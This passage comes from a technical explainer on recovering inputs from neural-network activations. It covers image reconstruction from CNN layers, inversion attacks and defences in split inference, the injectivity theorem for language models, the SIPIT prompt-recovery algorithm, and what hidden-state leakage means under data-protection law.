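| First and second fully connected | 4,096 each | Similar parts, partly rearranged | Blurred image with the right colours and rough positions |
| Third fully connected | 1,000 | A few recognisable elements | Blurred image with the right colours and rough positions |

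The decoder's error roughly doubled between the fifth convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. The decoder still recovered the colours and rough positions of objects from the last layer, whose 1,000 outputs are the network's scores for 1,000 classes. The search by Mahendran and Vedaldi had recovered neither from the deep layers, even though the information was there. Changing an object's colour or position probably changes the deep activations so little that the search had only a weak signal for correcting errors in either. A failed reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a layer has erased information.

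AlexNet's input has 227 × 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers. Any continuous map from all such inputs to lists of 9,216 numbers must give some different inputs the same output. The reconstructions work because photographs are only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the AlexNet layers together with the decoder to reconstruct images, they recovered the images almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer. Much of the loss of detail in the ordinary network therefore came from training it to classify, and the small number of outputs isn't the main reason for the loss.

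A decoder also adds information that the activations don't contain, based on other photographs, so a convincing reconstruction can be partly a guess. In another test, the researchers computed older, hand-designed image descriptors from greyscale versions of photographs and trained decoders to produce colour images from them. The decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, although their input contained no colour. They left some people grey and sometimes produced the wrong colour.

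Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced all positive outputs of the first fully connected layer with the same number, which left only the pattern of active and inactive neurons. The trained decoder's reconstructions hardly changed, even though exact recovery requires the values of the positive outputs to set up equations.

### Sending activations to a server

In *split inference*, a phone or other device runs the first layers of a network and sends their activations to a server, which runs the rest. This reduces the device's work and keeps the original picture off the server, but the server's operator could try to rebuild it from the activations. He, Zhang and Lee (2019) tested this threat in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*. *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, calls their work the first systematic study of the threat. It also distinguishes split inference from split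 learning, in which the two sides also exchange gradients during training.

He and colleagues considered three kinds of attacker. An attacker who knows the weights of the device's layers can search for an image whose activations match. One who doesn't know the weights, but can submit pictures and see their activations, can train a decoder to turn activations back into pictures. One with neither the weights nor that access can train a substitute for the device's layers that works with the server's layers, then run the search on the substitute.

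They scored reconstructions by *structural similarity* (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. They regarded reconstructions scoring below 0.3 as unrecognisable. The table shows their results for a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

| What the attacker has | Cut after 1st convolution | After 4th | After 6th |
|---|---|---|---|
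| Weights of the device's layers | 0.996 | 0.694 | 0.163 |
| Queries with similar photographs | 0.999 | 0.680 | 0.220 |
| Queries with random noise only | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.044 |
| Similar photographs and the layer structure, no queries | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.010 |
| Similar photographs only, no queries | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.079 |

The near-perfect scores in the first column are expected, because that cut comes before the first ReLU and the convolution applies 64 filters to an image with three colour channels, so the device sends far more numbers than the image contains. Deeper cuts gave much worse reconstructions, and their quality depended on whether the attacker had pictures similar to the private ones.

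He et al. recommend keeping at least one fully connected layer on the device, because reconstruction from a small digit-recognition network became much worse after such a layer. However, the attacker in that test could not query the network. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder had already recovered colours and rough positions from the activations after three fully connected layers.

Later attackers also had better models of natural images. In *DRAG*, Lei, Chen and Chen (2025) guided the search with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, instead of a simple smoothness penalty. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) uses a GAN, another kind of generator, for the same purpose. Lei, Chen and Chen's targets included CLIP and DINOv2, two widely used image encoders whose weights are public and therefore known to the attacker. They reconstructed inputs from deep layers, even when the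 encoders had been trained with defences that suppress information about the image, but they tested only ten images from each of three collections. A generator can also invent plausible details, so a sharp reconstruction isn't necessarily accurate.

### Sending only the largest activations

Sending fewer activations saves bandwidth, and some researchers have suggested that it also protects privacy. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) tested this on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, which they split after a ReLU at the end of its second group of layers. The device running the first part sent only the largest 5% of the activations. Its message contained the values of those activations and their positions in the layer, and they tried to rebuild the image from each separately.

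One attacker knew the network's weights and searched for an image with matching activations, while the other trained a decoder on a collection of related images. The table shows the results for small photographs from TinyImageNet, along with the server's classification accuracy.

| What the device sends | Accuracy | SSIM, search | SSIM, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 53.1% | 0.436 | 0.559 |
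| Largest 5%, values and positions | 52.2% | 0.213 | 0.435 |
| Largest 5%, positions only | 49.8% | 0.059 | 0.428 |
| Largest 5%, values at random positions | 16.2% | 0.038 | 0.145 |

The decoder rebuilt images almost as well from the positions alone as from the positions and values together. When it had the values without the true positions, it did no better than if it had always returned the average image. This agrees with what Dosovitskiy and Brox found in AlexNet eleven years earlier.

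Sending only the positions reduced bandwidth much more than it improved privacy. By the formula that Hoefler and colleagues use, the positions take about 0.29 bits per activation, compared with 16 bits for sending every activation in full. The message shrinks by a factor of 56, while the decoder's score falls only from 0.559 to 0.428.

A decoder trained on as few as 100 images did better than the search, which scored 0.059. Anyone who tested the positions only with the search might wrongly consider them harmless.

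### Shuffling the pieces of an image

Vision transformers offer another possible defence. They divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a vector, called a *token*. The device can shuffle the tokens before sending them, because the server's layers don't rely on their order. For a standard image of 224 × 224 pixels, the ViT-B/16 network uses 196 tokens of 768 numbers each, or 150,528 numbers in total, as many as the image contains. These networks usually apply GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, so the theorems about ReLU layers don't carry over directly.

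Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, showed that shuffling the tokens gives little protection, because each token still contains information about where its patch was in the image. Averaged over cuts after each of the first eleven blocks, an ordinary decoder scored an SSIM of 0.700 on ordered tokens from ImageNet photographs and 0.246 on shuffled ones. They then trained a small transformer to predict the tokens' original positions, put the tokens back in order and applied the ordinary decoder. The reconstructions were about as good as without shuffling. The attacker in this test could obtain activations for known images and trained on a quarter of the ImageNet training set.

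They then proposed a defence that removes the source of this information. A vision transformer normally adds a vector called a *positional embedding* to each token to mark its patch's location. They deleted these embeddings from the device's part of the network and retrained that part's blocks one at a time, so that the unchanged server still made similar predictions. In a stronger version, they also trained the blocks to cause errors in a position predictor.

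They tested both versions with shuffled tokens on ViT-B/16 and on MAE-B/16, which has the same structure but was first trained to fill in missing patches. The table gives the ranges for cuts after blocks 2, 4, 6 and 8.

| Network | Defence | SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Embeddings removed | 0.36–0.39 | 78–81% |
| ViT-B/16 | Also trained against a position predictor | 0.21–0.29 | 68–72% |
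| MAE-B/16 | Embeddings removed | 0.38–0.50 | 63–72% |
| MAE-B/16 | Also trained against a position predictor | 0.36–0.39 | 64–71% |

For ViT-B/16, the stronger version lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points at each cut. For MAE-B/16, it changed accuracy by only about one point in either direction. Leggio and colleagues retrained their attack on each defended network, which makes the test more convincing than one without retraining. A different kind of attack might still do better, such as one that fits the patches together by their content.

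### Collisions do not make a layer private

A layer with collisions does not necessarily protect its inputs. For example, if a layer copies every pixel of a photograph except one, each output has infinitely many possible inputs, but anyone who sees the output can still see the photograph.

The positions sent in the experiment by Hoefler and colleagues are a less artificial case. There are only finitely many sets of positions but infinitely many possible images, so some different images must share the same set. The decoder still produced recognisable pictures. Face-recognition software compared reconstructed faces with a gallery that held one other photograph of each person, and it picked out the right person far more often than chance, even where fine visual detail was missing.

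Collisions protect an input only if several *plausible* inputs share its output and differ in what the person wants to hide. They may not protect the 3 that Behrmann and colleagues altered to look like a 6 and a 4, because someone who knows what handwritten digits normally look like might reject the altered images as unnatural and correctly guess the 3.

Collisions can also be too rare to matter, as they are for randomly drawn inputs to the random layer with 1,000 inputs and 3,500 neurons.

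### Injectivity does not make a layer easy to invert

An injective layer does not necessarily expose its input, either. An attacker may not have the exact output, and a badly conditioned layer can turn slight noise or rounding into a large error in the recovered input. Behrmann and colleagues cite i-RevNet, an image classifier designed to be invertible up to its last layer. Its inverse is highly unstable because large changes to the input in some directions barely affect the activations.

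An attacker also needs to know the layer's weights. Suppose a layer outputs (ReLU(Bx), ReLU(−Bx)), where B is an invertible matrix. Subtracting the second half of the output from the first gives Bx. If Bx is nonzero, an attacker who knows only that B is invertible can't rule out any nonzero input, because some invertible matrix maps each one to Bx.

An attacker who can query the layer can get around this protection. By submitting the n inputs that have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the attacker can read off the columns of B one by one and then invert every later output. He and colleagues found the same pattern at the first convolution. An attacker without the weights, the layer structure or queries scored only 0.155, but one who could submit random noise recovered the images almost perfectly. Keeping the weights secret is also impossible if the device runs a public encoder such as CLIP.

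### Limits on every attacker

A failed attack doesn't show that a picture can't be rebuilt, so some researchers have looked for a lower bound on the reconstruction error of any attacker, including one who knows the encoder (the device's part of the network). *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng et al., 2023) derives such a bound for encoders that add random noise to their output. The bound uses *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly a small change in the input affects the distribution of the noisy output. When it is low, the output contains little evidence about which of two similar inputs produced it.

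Suppose the encoder adds independent normal noise of variance σ² to each output. Then the average squared error per input coordinate is at least

n / (T/σ² + P).

T is the sum of the squares of all the encoder's partial derivatives, averaged over the inputs. For a ReLU layer, this is the sum of the squared lengths of the active units' weight vectors, averaged over the inputs. P measures how much the attacker knows about the input beforehand. If the input consists of n independent standard normal numbers, then P = n.

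For such inputs and an encoder that leaves all lengths unchanged, T also equals n, and the bound becomes σ²/(1 + σ²). An attacker who sees nothing and always guesses zero has an average squared error of 1. The bound guarantees at least half that error only if σ² is at least 1, meaning the noise is at least as strong as the signal.

How much the noise reduces accuracy depends on the task. If a classification depends on the average of 10,000 activations, independent noise of variance 1 on each shifts that average by about 0.01. If it depends on a few activations, the same noise can ruin it. According to *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026), Carlini and colleagues proved that an encoding can't both remain useful and make different inputs nearly indistinguishable. Bounds on reconstruction error are meant to give a weaker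 guarantee, that nobody can rebuild the input precisely.

The bound by Maeng and colleagues can be far too low. Suppose the input has two independent standard normal coordinates, and the encoder sends the first with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and drops the second. An attacker can only guess the second coordinate, so the average error per coordinate is at least 0.505. The bound gives 2/(100 + 2), or about 0.02. It adds up the information in all directions before taking the inverse, so the large amount of information about the first coordinate makes the bound small even though the second is lost.

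Hwang and colleagues take the inverse before adding up the directions. In this example, their bound is exactly 0.505. They also derive a bound for encoders without noise. This bound is larger when there are more directions that the encoder ignores at every input, and when those directions are hard to guess from knowledge of typical images.

This version can miss much of what ReLU erases, because ReLU erases different directions at different inputs. In the three-neuron layer with zero thresholds and normally distributed inputs, only one neuron is active for half of the inputs, so the output leaves one direction undetermined. But every direction affects the output at some inputs, so the noise-free bound is zero.

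To get more informative values, Hwang and colleagues also treat a direction as ignored if its average squared effect is less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest direction's. Without noise, an attacker could in principle still use such a weak signal, so this threshold makes the result an estimate instead of a guarantee.

In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, no attack had an error below the bounds. The bounds were close to the attackers' error for many linear encoders but looser for deeper, trained networks. Either the theory doesn't cover some of what makes deep networks hard to invert, or better attacks exist. The tests used images with slight added noise, because ordinary images don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

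Squared error is also an imperfect measure of privacy. On MNIST, an attacker can get a fairly low error by drawing white squiggles on a black background, without learning which digit the image shows. Hwang and colleagues therefore derived a similar bound for LPIPS, which uses a trained network's activations to measure how different two images look. This bound also held in every test, but among encoders with few outputs it hardly changed with the number of outputs, so it is of little use for comparing them.

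## A language model: text recovered from hidden states

A language model splits its input text, the *prompt*, into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. A *hidden state* is the list for one token after one layer. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state in the final layer. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, each hidden state has 768 numbers.

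In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that when a model's initial parameters are random, different prompts give different last hidden states with probability one. The theorem is about *decoder-only transformers*, the kind of network behind most chatbots, in which a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The theorem doesn't cover the text the model writes, so two prompts can still lead to the same reply.

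### Why colliding layers don't make prompts collide

The individual parts of a transformer can give the same output for different inputs. For example, LayerNorm, a common normalisation step, subtracts the mean of a list from every entry, so adding 1 to all entries doesn't change its output. But the possible inputs to a language model are a finite set of prompts rather than a continuum. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads at most 1,024 of them at once, which gives about 10^4,814 possible prompts.

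A layer with one input x and one weight w shows why this matters. GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that GPT-2 uses, returns about −0.154 for both −0.5 and −1.05, so the layer GELU(wx) has different inputs that give the same output, whatever w is. Suppose only the inputs 1 and 2 can occur.

| Layer | Weights w for which 1 and 2 collide |
|---|---|
| ReLU(wx) | All w ≤ 0 |
| GELU(wx) | Only w = 0 and w ≈ −0.51 |
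| x + ReLU(wx) | None |

If w comes from a normal distribution, the two inputs collide half the time with ReLU and with probability zero with GELU.

The last layer in the table adds its input back to its output, as transformers do around each of their main blocks. This *residual connection* carries x past the ReLU even when the ReLU returns zero. Inputs can still collide, since x − ReLU(x) is zero for all positive x. But x + v·ReLU(wx) gives the same result for x = 1 and x = 2 only if w is positive and vw = −1, which has probability zero for random weights.

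### The proof

Nikolaou and colleagues apply the same reasoning to all of a model's parameters θ at once. For two fixed prompts, let D(θ) be the squared distance between their last hidden states. The prompts collide exactly when D(θ) = 0.

The function D is *real-analytic*, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. D has this property because a transformer combines real-analytic parts, such as exponentials, products and GELU, in ways that preserve it. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of *measure zero*, which has no volume, just as a curve has no area. This isn't true of ReLU, which is not real-analytic, because ReLU is zero on half of the number line and positive on the other half.

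So we only need to find one parameter setting that gives the two prompts different states. If their last tokens differ, we can switch off the rest of the network so that the last state depends only on the last token and its position. If only earlier tokens differ, we can set an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, to copy the first differing token to the last position. D therefore isn't zero everywhere, and the probability that these two prompts collide under random parameters is zero.

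There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that at least one pair collides is also zero. This step would fail for a continuum of inputs. For example, any two fixed, different inputs to GELU(wx) give the same output for almost no w, but for every w, some pair of different inputs does.

Training could in principle undo this. For example, if the loss is θ²/2, one step of gradient descent with step size 1 moves every θ to zero. The proof rules out such a collapse for transformers by treating each training step as a map from old parameters to new ones. This map is also real-analytic, and its Jacobian determinant, which measures how it changes volumes, is nonzero for at least one parameter setting. The determinant is therefore nonzero almost everywhere, so a step can't flatten a region of parameters into a set of measure zero. After any finite number of steps, the probability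 of a collision is still zero.

### Which models the theorem covers

Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek. All of them use GELU, the similar function SiLU, or variants that multiply one of these by a separate linear function of the input. These activations are all real-analytic.

The theorem doesn't cover transformers with ReLU, but residual connections may well still give different prompts different hidden states, as in the small example. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, suggests that a similar proof would work for ReLU but doesn't carry it out.

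The survey covers only activation functions, but some of the 18 models have another part that isn't real-analytic. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 send each token only to the few subnetworks, called experts, that score highest for it. A tiny change in the parameters can change which experts are chosen and make the output jump. The theorem as stated doesn't cover this routing step.

It also assumes plain gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1, with gradients computed on single examples, batches or all the data. Von Strauss extends the argument to other smooth training methods, including the widely used Adam optimiser, but not to training that clips gradients or uses low-precision numbers.

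Someone could also create a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token at the network's input. Any two prompts that differ only in which of these tokens they use would then have the same hidden states.

### Recovering a prompt with SIPIT

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. It needs the model's weights and the states of all tokens at one layer, not just the last token's state. It works from left to right:

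1. The first token's hidden state depends only on the first token. SIPIT runs candidate tokens through the model until one gives the observed state.
2. It keeps that token, appends candidates for the second token, and compares the results with the second observed state.
3. It continues in this way to the end of the prompt.

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". SIPIT first compares the states for "a", "b" and "c" with the first observed state, and "a" matches. It then compares the states for "a a", "a b" and "a c" with the second observed state.

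A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V therefore takes at most T × V tests, or about a million for 20 tokens in GPT-2. Checking whole prompts would take up to V^T tests, or about 10^94 for the same example. SIPIT usually needs far fewer than T × V tests because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. It adjusts a trial embedding to bring the resulting state closer to the observed one, then tests the untried token whose embedding is nearest to the trial embedding.

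Small errors in the observed states don't prevent recovery of the text. If each error is less than half the distance between the states of the two closest candidates, only the true token's state lies within half that distance of the observed state.

| Model | Method | Prompt length | Mean time | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | SIPIT | 20 tokens | 28 s | 100% |
| GPT-2 small | Candidates in random order | 20 tokens | 3,890 s | 100% |
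| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | SIPIT | 10 tokens | 112 s | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | SIPIT | 10 tokens | 549 s | 100% |

The GPT-2 tests used 100 prompts, 10 of which were random token sequences, and the other tests used 50 prompts per model. On average, SIPIT tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token, or roughly 60 candidates in Mistral and 270 in Llama. In another test, it recovered all 150 GPT-2 prompts of 100 tokens, taking about two minutes for each.

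*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) studied a slower variant on GPT-2 small. The variant also goes through the final-layer states from left to right, but it finishes adjusting the trial embedding before it tests any real tokens. With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidates per token, it recovered 66.9% of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts.

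They credit the longer candidate list for the improvement, but they had also doubled the number of adjustments. In a separate test with 2,000 candidates, 2,000 adjustments gave about 84%, so both changes probably helped. SIPIT recovered all of the first 100 prompts at 0.65 seconds per token, while the slower variant recovered 96% of them at 30.6 seconds per token.

An attacker can tell whether a recovery has worked without knowing the original text. Słowikowski and Majewski fed each recovered prompt back into the model and compared the resulting hidden states with the original ones. By the end of the prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong recoveries than for correct ones.

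They also suggest that passwords and names may be easier to recover than ordinary prose, because most errors involved common words. Of 542 wrong tokens, 417 began with a space, and "the", "and" and "of" were among the most frequent. But most tokens in English text begin with a space, and common words would account for many of the errors even if every token were equally hard to recover. Testing the idea would require knowing the error rate for each kind of token.

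### How far apart the hidden states are

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code by comparing the last hidden states of all 5 billion pairs. They tested several sizes of GPT-2 and Gemma 3 along with the four models in the table, and counted two states as colliding if they were less than 10^−6 apart. They found no collisions. The table shows the smallest distances.

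| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

In tests on Llama and Qwen models, von Strauss found that the hidden-state vectors get longer with depth. When the separation between them was divided by their average length, it stayed roughly the same from layer to layer. The growing distances therefore don't necessarily mean that deeper layers separate prompts better.

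In a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose states were closest to another prompt's and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. They appear to have compared only extensions of the same prompt, because that gives about 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3, whose vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens. For GPT-2, which has a smaller vocabulary, it gives only about 13 billion.

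Some of the closest pairs in Llama and Mistral were nearly identical pieces of Python code. In most of these pairs, the only difference was extra line breaks at the end of one piece.

### Finite precision

The theorem treats parameters and hidden states as real numbers, but a computer stores both with limited precision. The parameter settings that a computer can store form a finite set, which itself has measure zero, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't establish anything about any particular stored model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) builds on the theorem and mentions finite precision as a caveat.

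If GPT-2 small stores each of the 768 numbers in a hidden state with 16 bits, some prompts must share a last state. That state can take at most 2^12,288 values, but there are about 2^15,992 prompts of 1,024 tokens. Nearly all these prompts are gibberish, so this doesn't show that two texts a person might write would ever share a last state.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, use a similar count to show that a transformer can distinguish only finitely many inputs of a given length. They conclude that there are texts no prompt can make the model write.

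Some colliding prompts are short and easy to describe. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024), which appeared before the theorem, proved that repeating the last token of a sequence changes the final state less and less as the sequence grows, provided that information about positions fades with distance. Attention computes weighted averages, and one more copy of a token hardly changes the average of a long list. For example, the average of a zero and 50 ones is 50/51, and adding another one makes it 51/52. In bfloat16, both averages round to 251/256.

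In Gemma 7B, the states for two strings of ones that differed by a single digit were almost indistinguishable at machine precision after about 50 digits. Inserting a comma after every third digit kept the states apart. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that distances are positive, not that they exceed the rounding error. The 100,000 prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues sampled probably contained few such strings.

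*Quantisation*, which stores numbers with very few bits to save memory, can make collisions more common, depending on whether it applies to the weights or the hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues quantised the weights of three models to 4 and 8 bits and still found no collisions. When only the weights are quantised, the hidden states can still take many finely spaced values.

The paper reports that quantisation more than doubled the smallest distance between states, but with 4-bit weights this was true only for Phi-4-mini. The distance rose from 1.274 to 2.281 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.136 to 1.748 for Mistral-7B. The starting values also differ from those in the earlier table, where the smallest final-layer distance for Llama is 0.620.

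Von Strauss instead rounded the hidden states, using up to 100,000 texts. There were no collisions with 8 bits per number, but with 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding was especially coarse because the largest number in each layer set the spacing for all the others. Two of Llama's states, which have 4,096 numbers each, are certain to stay different only if they are more than 64 times that spacing apart.

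### Added noise

A service could add random noise to hidden states before storing them. The protection this gives depends on the size of the noise relative to the states. *DeepInvert* (2026) tests this defence using the same size of noise for every model. The values in the hidden states were on average 6.5 times as large as the noise for Llama3-8B but only 1.5 times as large for Qwen3.5-27B, and attacks recovered less text from Qwen.

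In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) looked for noise that protects the prompt without ruining the model's predictions. The attacker tried to pick the prompt that had produced a noisy last-token state from a large collection of candidates. Bell tested 1,536 ways of distributing normal noise across the directions of the hidden state. None gave both moderate privacy and moderately good predictions.

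One design in Mistral-7B put the noise in directions that distinguish prompts but matter little to the predictions. An attacker who knew the shape of the noise could give less weight to those directions, and was right every time. An attacker who simply chose the nearest candidate was right only 7% of the time, compared with 93–95% for other noise that changed the predictions equally. This design also changed the predictions so much that the model would have been of little use.

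Another design kept the best attacker's success rate at or below 0.1% in every model and layer tested, but it reduced accuracy too much to be a compromise.

### Recovery from less information

SIPIT has the states of all tokens, so it only has to choose one token at a time. Recovering a prompt from the last state alone is harder, because an attacker has to distinguish all possible prompts at once. By the theorem, the last state almost surely determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. Bell incorrectly describes SIPIT as working from a single state.

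Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, calls a model invertible if someone can find and run an inverse with a reasonable amount of computing, and sets the limit at about 96 hours on a V100 graphics processor. Badger argues that uniqueness is the wrong test because different inputs almost always give different states in any practical combination of model and data set, so nearly every model passes.

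To apply this test, Badger froze a small transformer and trained a decoder to rebuild 512-token passages from the last token's final hidden state, a vector of 512 numbers.

| How the transformer was trained | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 4.7% |
| To predict the next token | 5.0% |
| To reproduce its whole input | 33.5% |

A state of this size can clearly hold more recoverable text than next-token training puts in it. Badger concludes that the states of ordinary language models contain little information about the input, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that this decoder could extract little. A better decoder might recover more, as with trained image networks.

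An attacker may not have access to a hidden state, since some services reveal only the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. In September 2026, Hu and colleagues sketched a proof that these probabilities also almost surely differ for any two different prompts. The probabilities are also a real-analytic function of the parameters, so it is again enough to find one parameter setting for which they differ.

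Hu and colleagues used this to study *subliminal learning*, in which a model passes on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. They told a model in a hidden prompt that it loved a certain animal, had it write 10,000 sequences of numbers, and tried to work out the prompt from the numbers. In theory, with unlimited data, no other prompt would fit the numbers as well. Their search found the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, but not the original wording. For "You love cats", one result described an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

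### Present, readable and used

Researchers who study how language models work often ask what information a hidden state contains. The question has at least three meanings, and injectivity answers only one of them.

Information is present in a state if some calculation can recover it from that state. If no two prompts share a state, a lookup table could turn each state back into its prompt, so every fact about the prompt is present, even one no model is likely to need, such as whether the prompt's number of letters is prime. The theorem also holds for untrained models, so the presence of information isn't evidence that the model has learned anything about it.

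**Information is readable if a simple probe can recover it.** A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train on hidden states. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, a and b, each either 1 or −1. The state contains the information about whether a and b are equal, because ab is 1 if they are and −1 if they aren't. But a linear probe can't read it, because no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

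**A model uses information in its hidden state if that information affects its output.** To test this, researchers have to change the information and see whether the output changes. A successful probe isn't enough, because it may recover information that has no effect on the output.

Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and ended each with the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". All three models they tested predicted "dog" and didn't need the passage to do so, yet no two passages gave the same last state. In Mistral, the two closest final-layer states were 3.49 apart.

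Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the information is still there. That follows from the theorem, apart from the limits of precision. But they also call injectivity a sound foundation for probing and causal studies, which is too generous. Injectivity guarantees that the information is present, but it doesn't help researchers determine which information the model uses.

Bell compared the directions in which prompts differ with the directions in which small changes most affect the predictions. In models such as Mistral-7B, 128 directions out of several thousand accounted for almost all of the predictions' sensitivity to small changes, but they captured only about as much of the difference between prompts as 128 random directions would. Much of what distinguishes prompts therefore seems to lie in directions where small changes hardly affect the next token.

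However, a model can be sensitive to small changes along a direction without relying on that direction for its predictions. Removing the 128 directions barely changed Mistral's predictions, while keeping only those directions ruined its predictions. Bell also estimated the directions for the larger models from just 200 examples, and different halves of the data gave different directions.

### Approximate preimages

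If each state comes from only one prompt, its exact preimage is just that prompt, which doesn't show which of the prompt's features the state represents most strongly. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar, Goyal and Hahn (2024) therefore studied *approximate* preimages, which contain all inputs whose activations lie within a chosen distance of the observed one. The activation strongly encodes the features that these inputs share and depends little or not at all on those that vary among them.

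Listing all such inputs is impractical, so Huang and colleagues trained a decoder to generate inputs from an activation. They then ran these inputs through the original model to check that the resulting activations were close enough to the original one. In a small transformer trained to count how often a letter occurs in a string, the approximate preimages of some activations were many different strings with the same count. They also intervened on the model's activations to test whether it used the decoded information.

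The result depends on the chosen distance, since too small a distance leaves only the original input and too large a distance leaves inputs with nothing in common. The pairs of code that differed only in their final line breaks suggest what approximate preimages look like in larger models. The extra line breaks do change the hidden states of Llama and Mistral, but only slightly.

Von Strauss counted pairs of prompts whose hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were within 0.01 of each other. At full precision, these made up an appreciable share of all pairs only in the first few layers. After rounding to 4 bits, they appeared throughout the network and became much more common in the last third of the layers.

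### Stored and shared hidden states

Companies may store hidden states to avoid repeating calculations, or send them between computers, as in split inference. Nikolaou and colleagues call these states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that they should be subject to the same data-protection obligations as the text. Słowikowski and Majewski also recommend treating final-layer states and the original text as equally sensitive.

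In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's parameters are not personal data. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument concerns traces of training data in the parameters. It doesn't address the hidden states that a model computes from a user's prompt.

The case that text can be recovered from hidden states is strongest when someone has the states of all tokens and knows the model's weights, as the operator of a server running an open model would. SIPIT then recovers the prompt exactly, at least for the short prompts tested. Secret weights, added noise or coarse rounding can make recovery harder, but each defence would need to be tested against an attacker who knows about it.

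A single last-token state is harder to turn back into text, but someone who already suspects what the prompt says can test the guess by running the suspected text through the model and comparing the two states. For ordinary text at normal precision, a match is strong evidence that the guess is correct word for word.

Injectivity alone doesn't settle the legal question. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whether data relate to an identifiable person depends partly on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify that person. How hard the text is to recover and what it says therefore both matter. A question about tomorrow's weather may not be personal data either as text or as hidden states, whereas a question that names a patient and a diagnosis would be.
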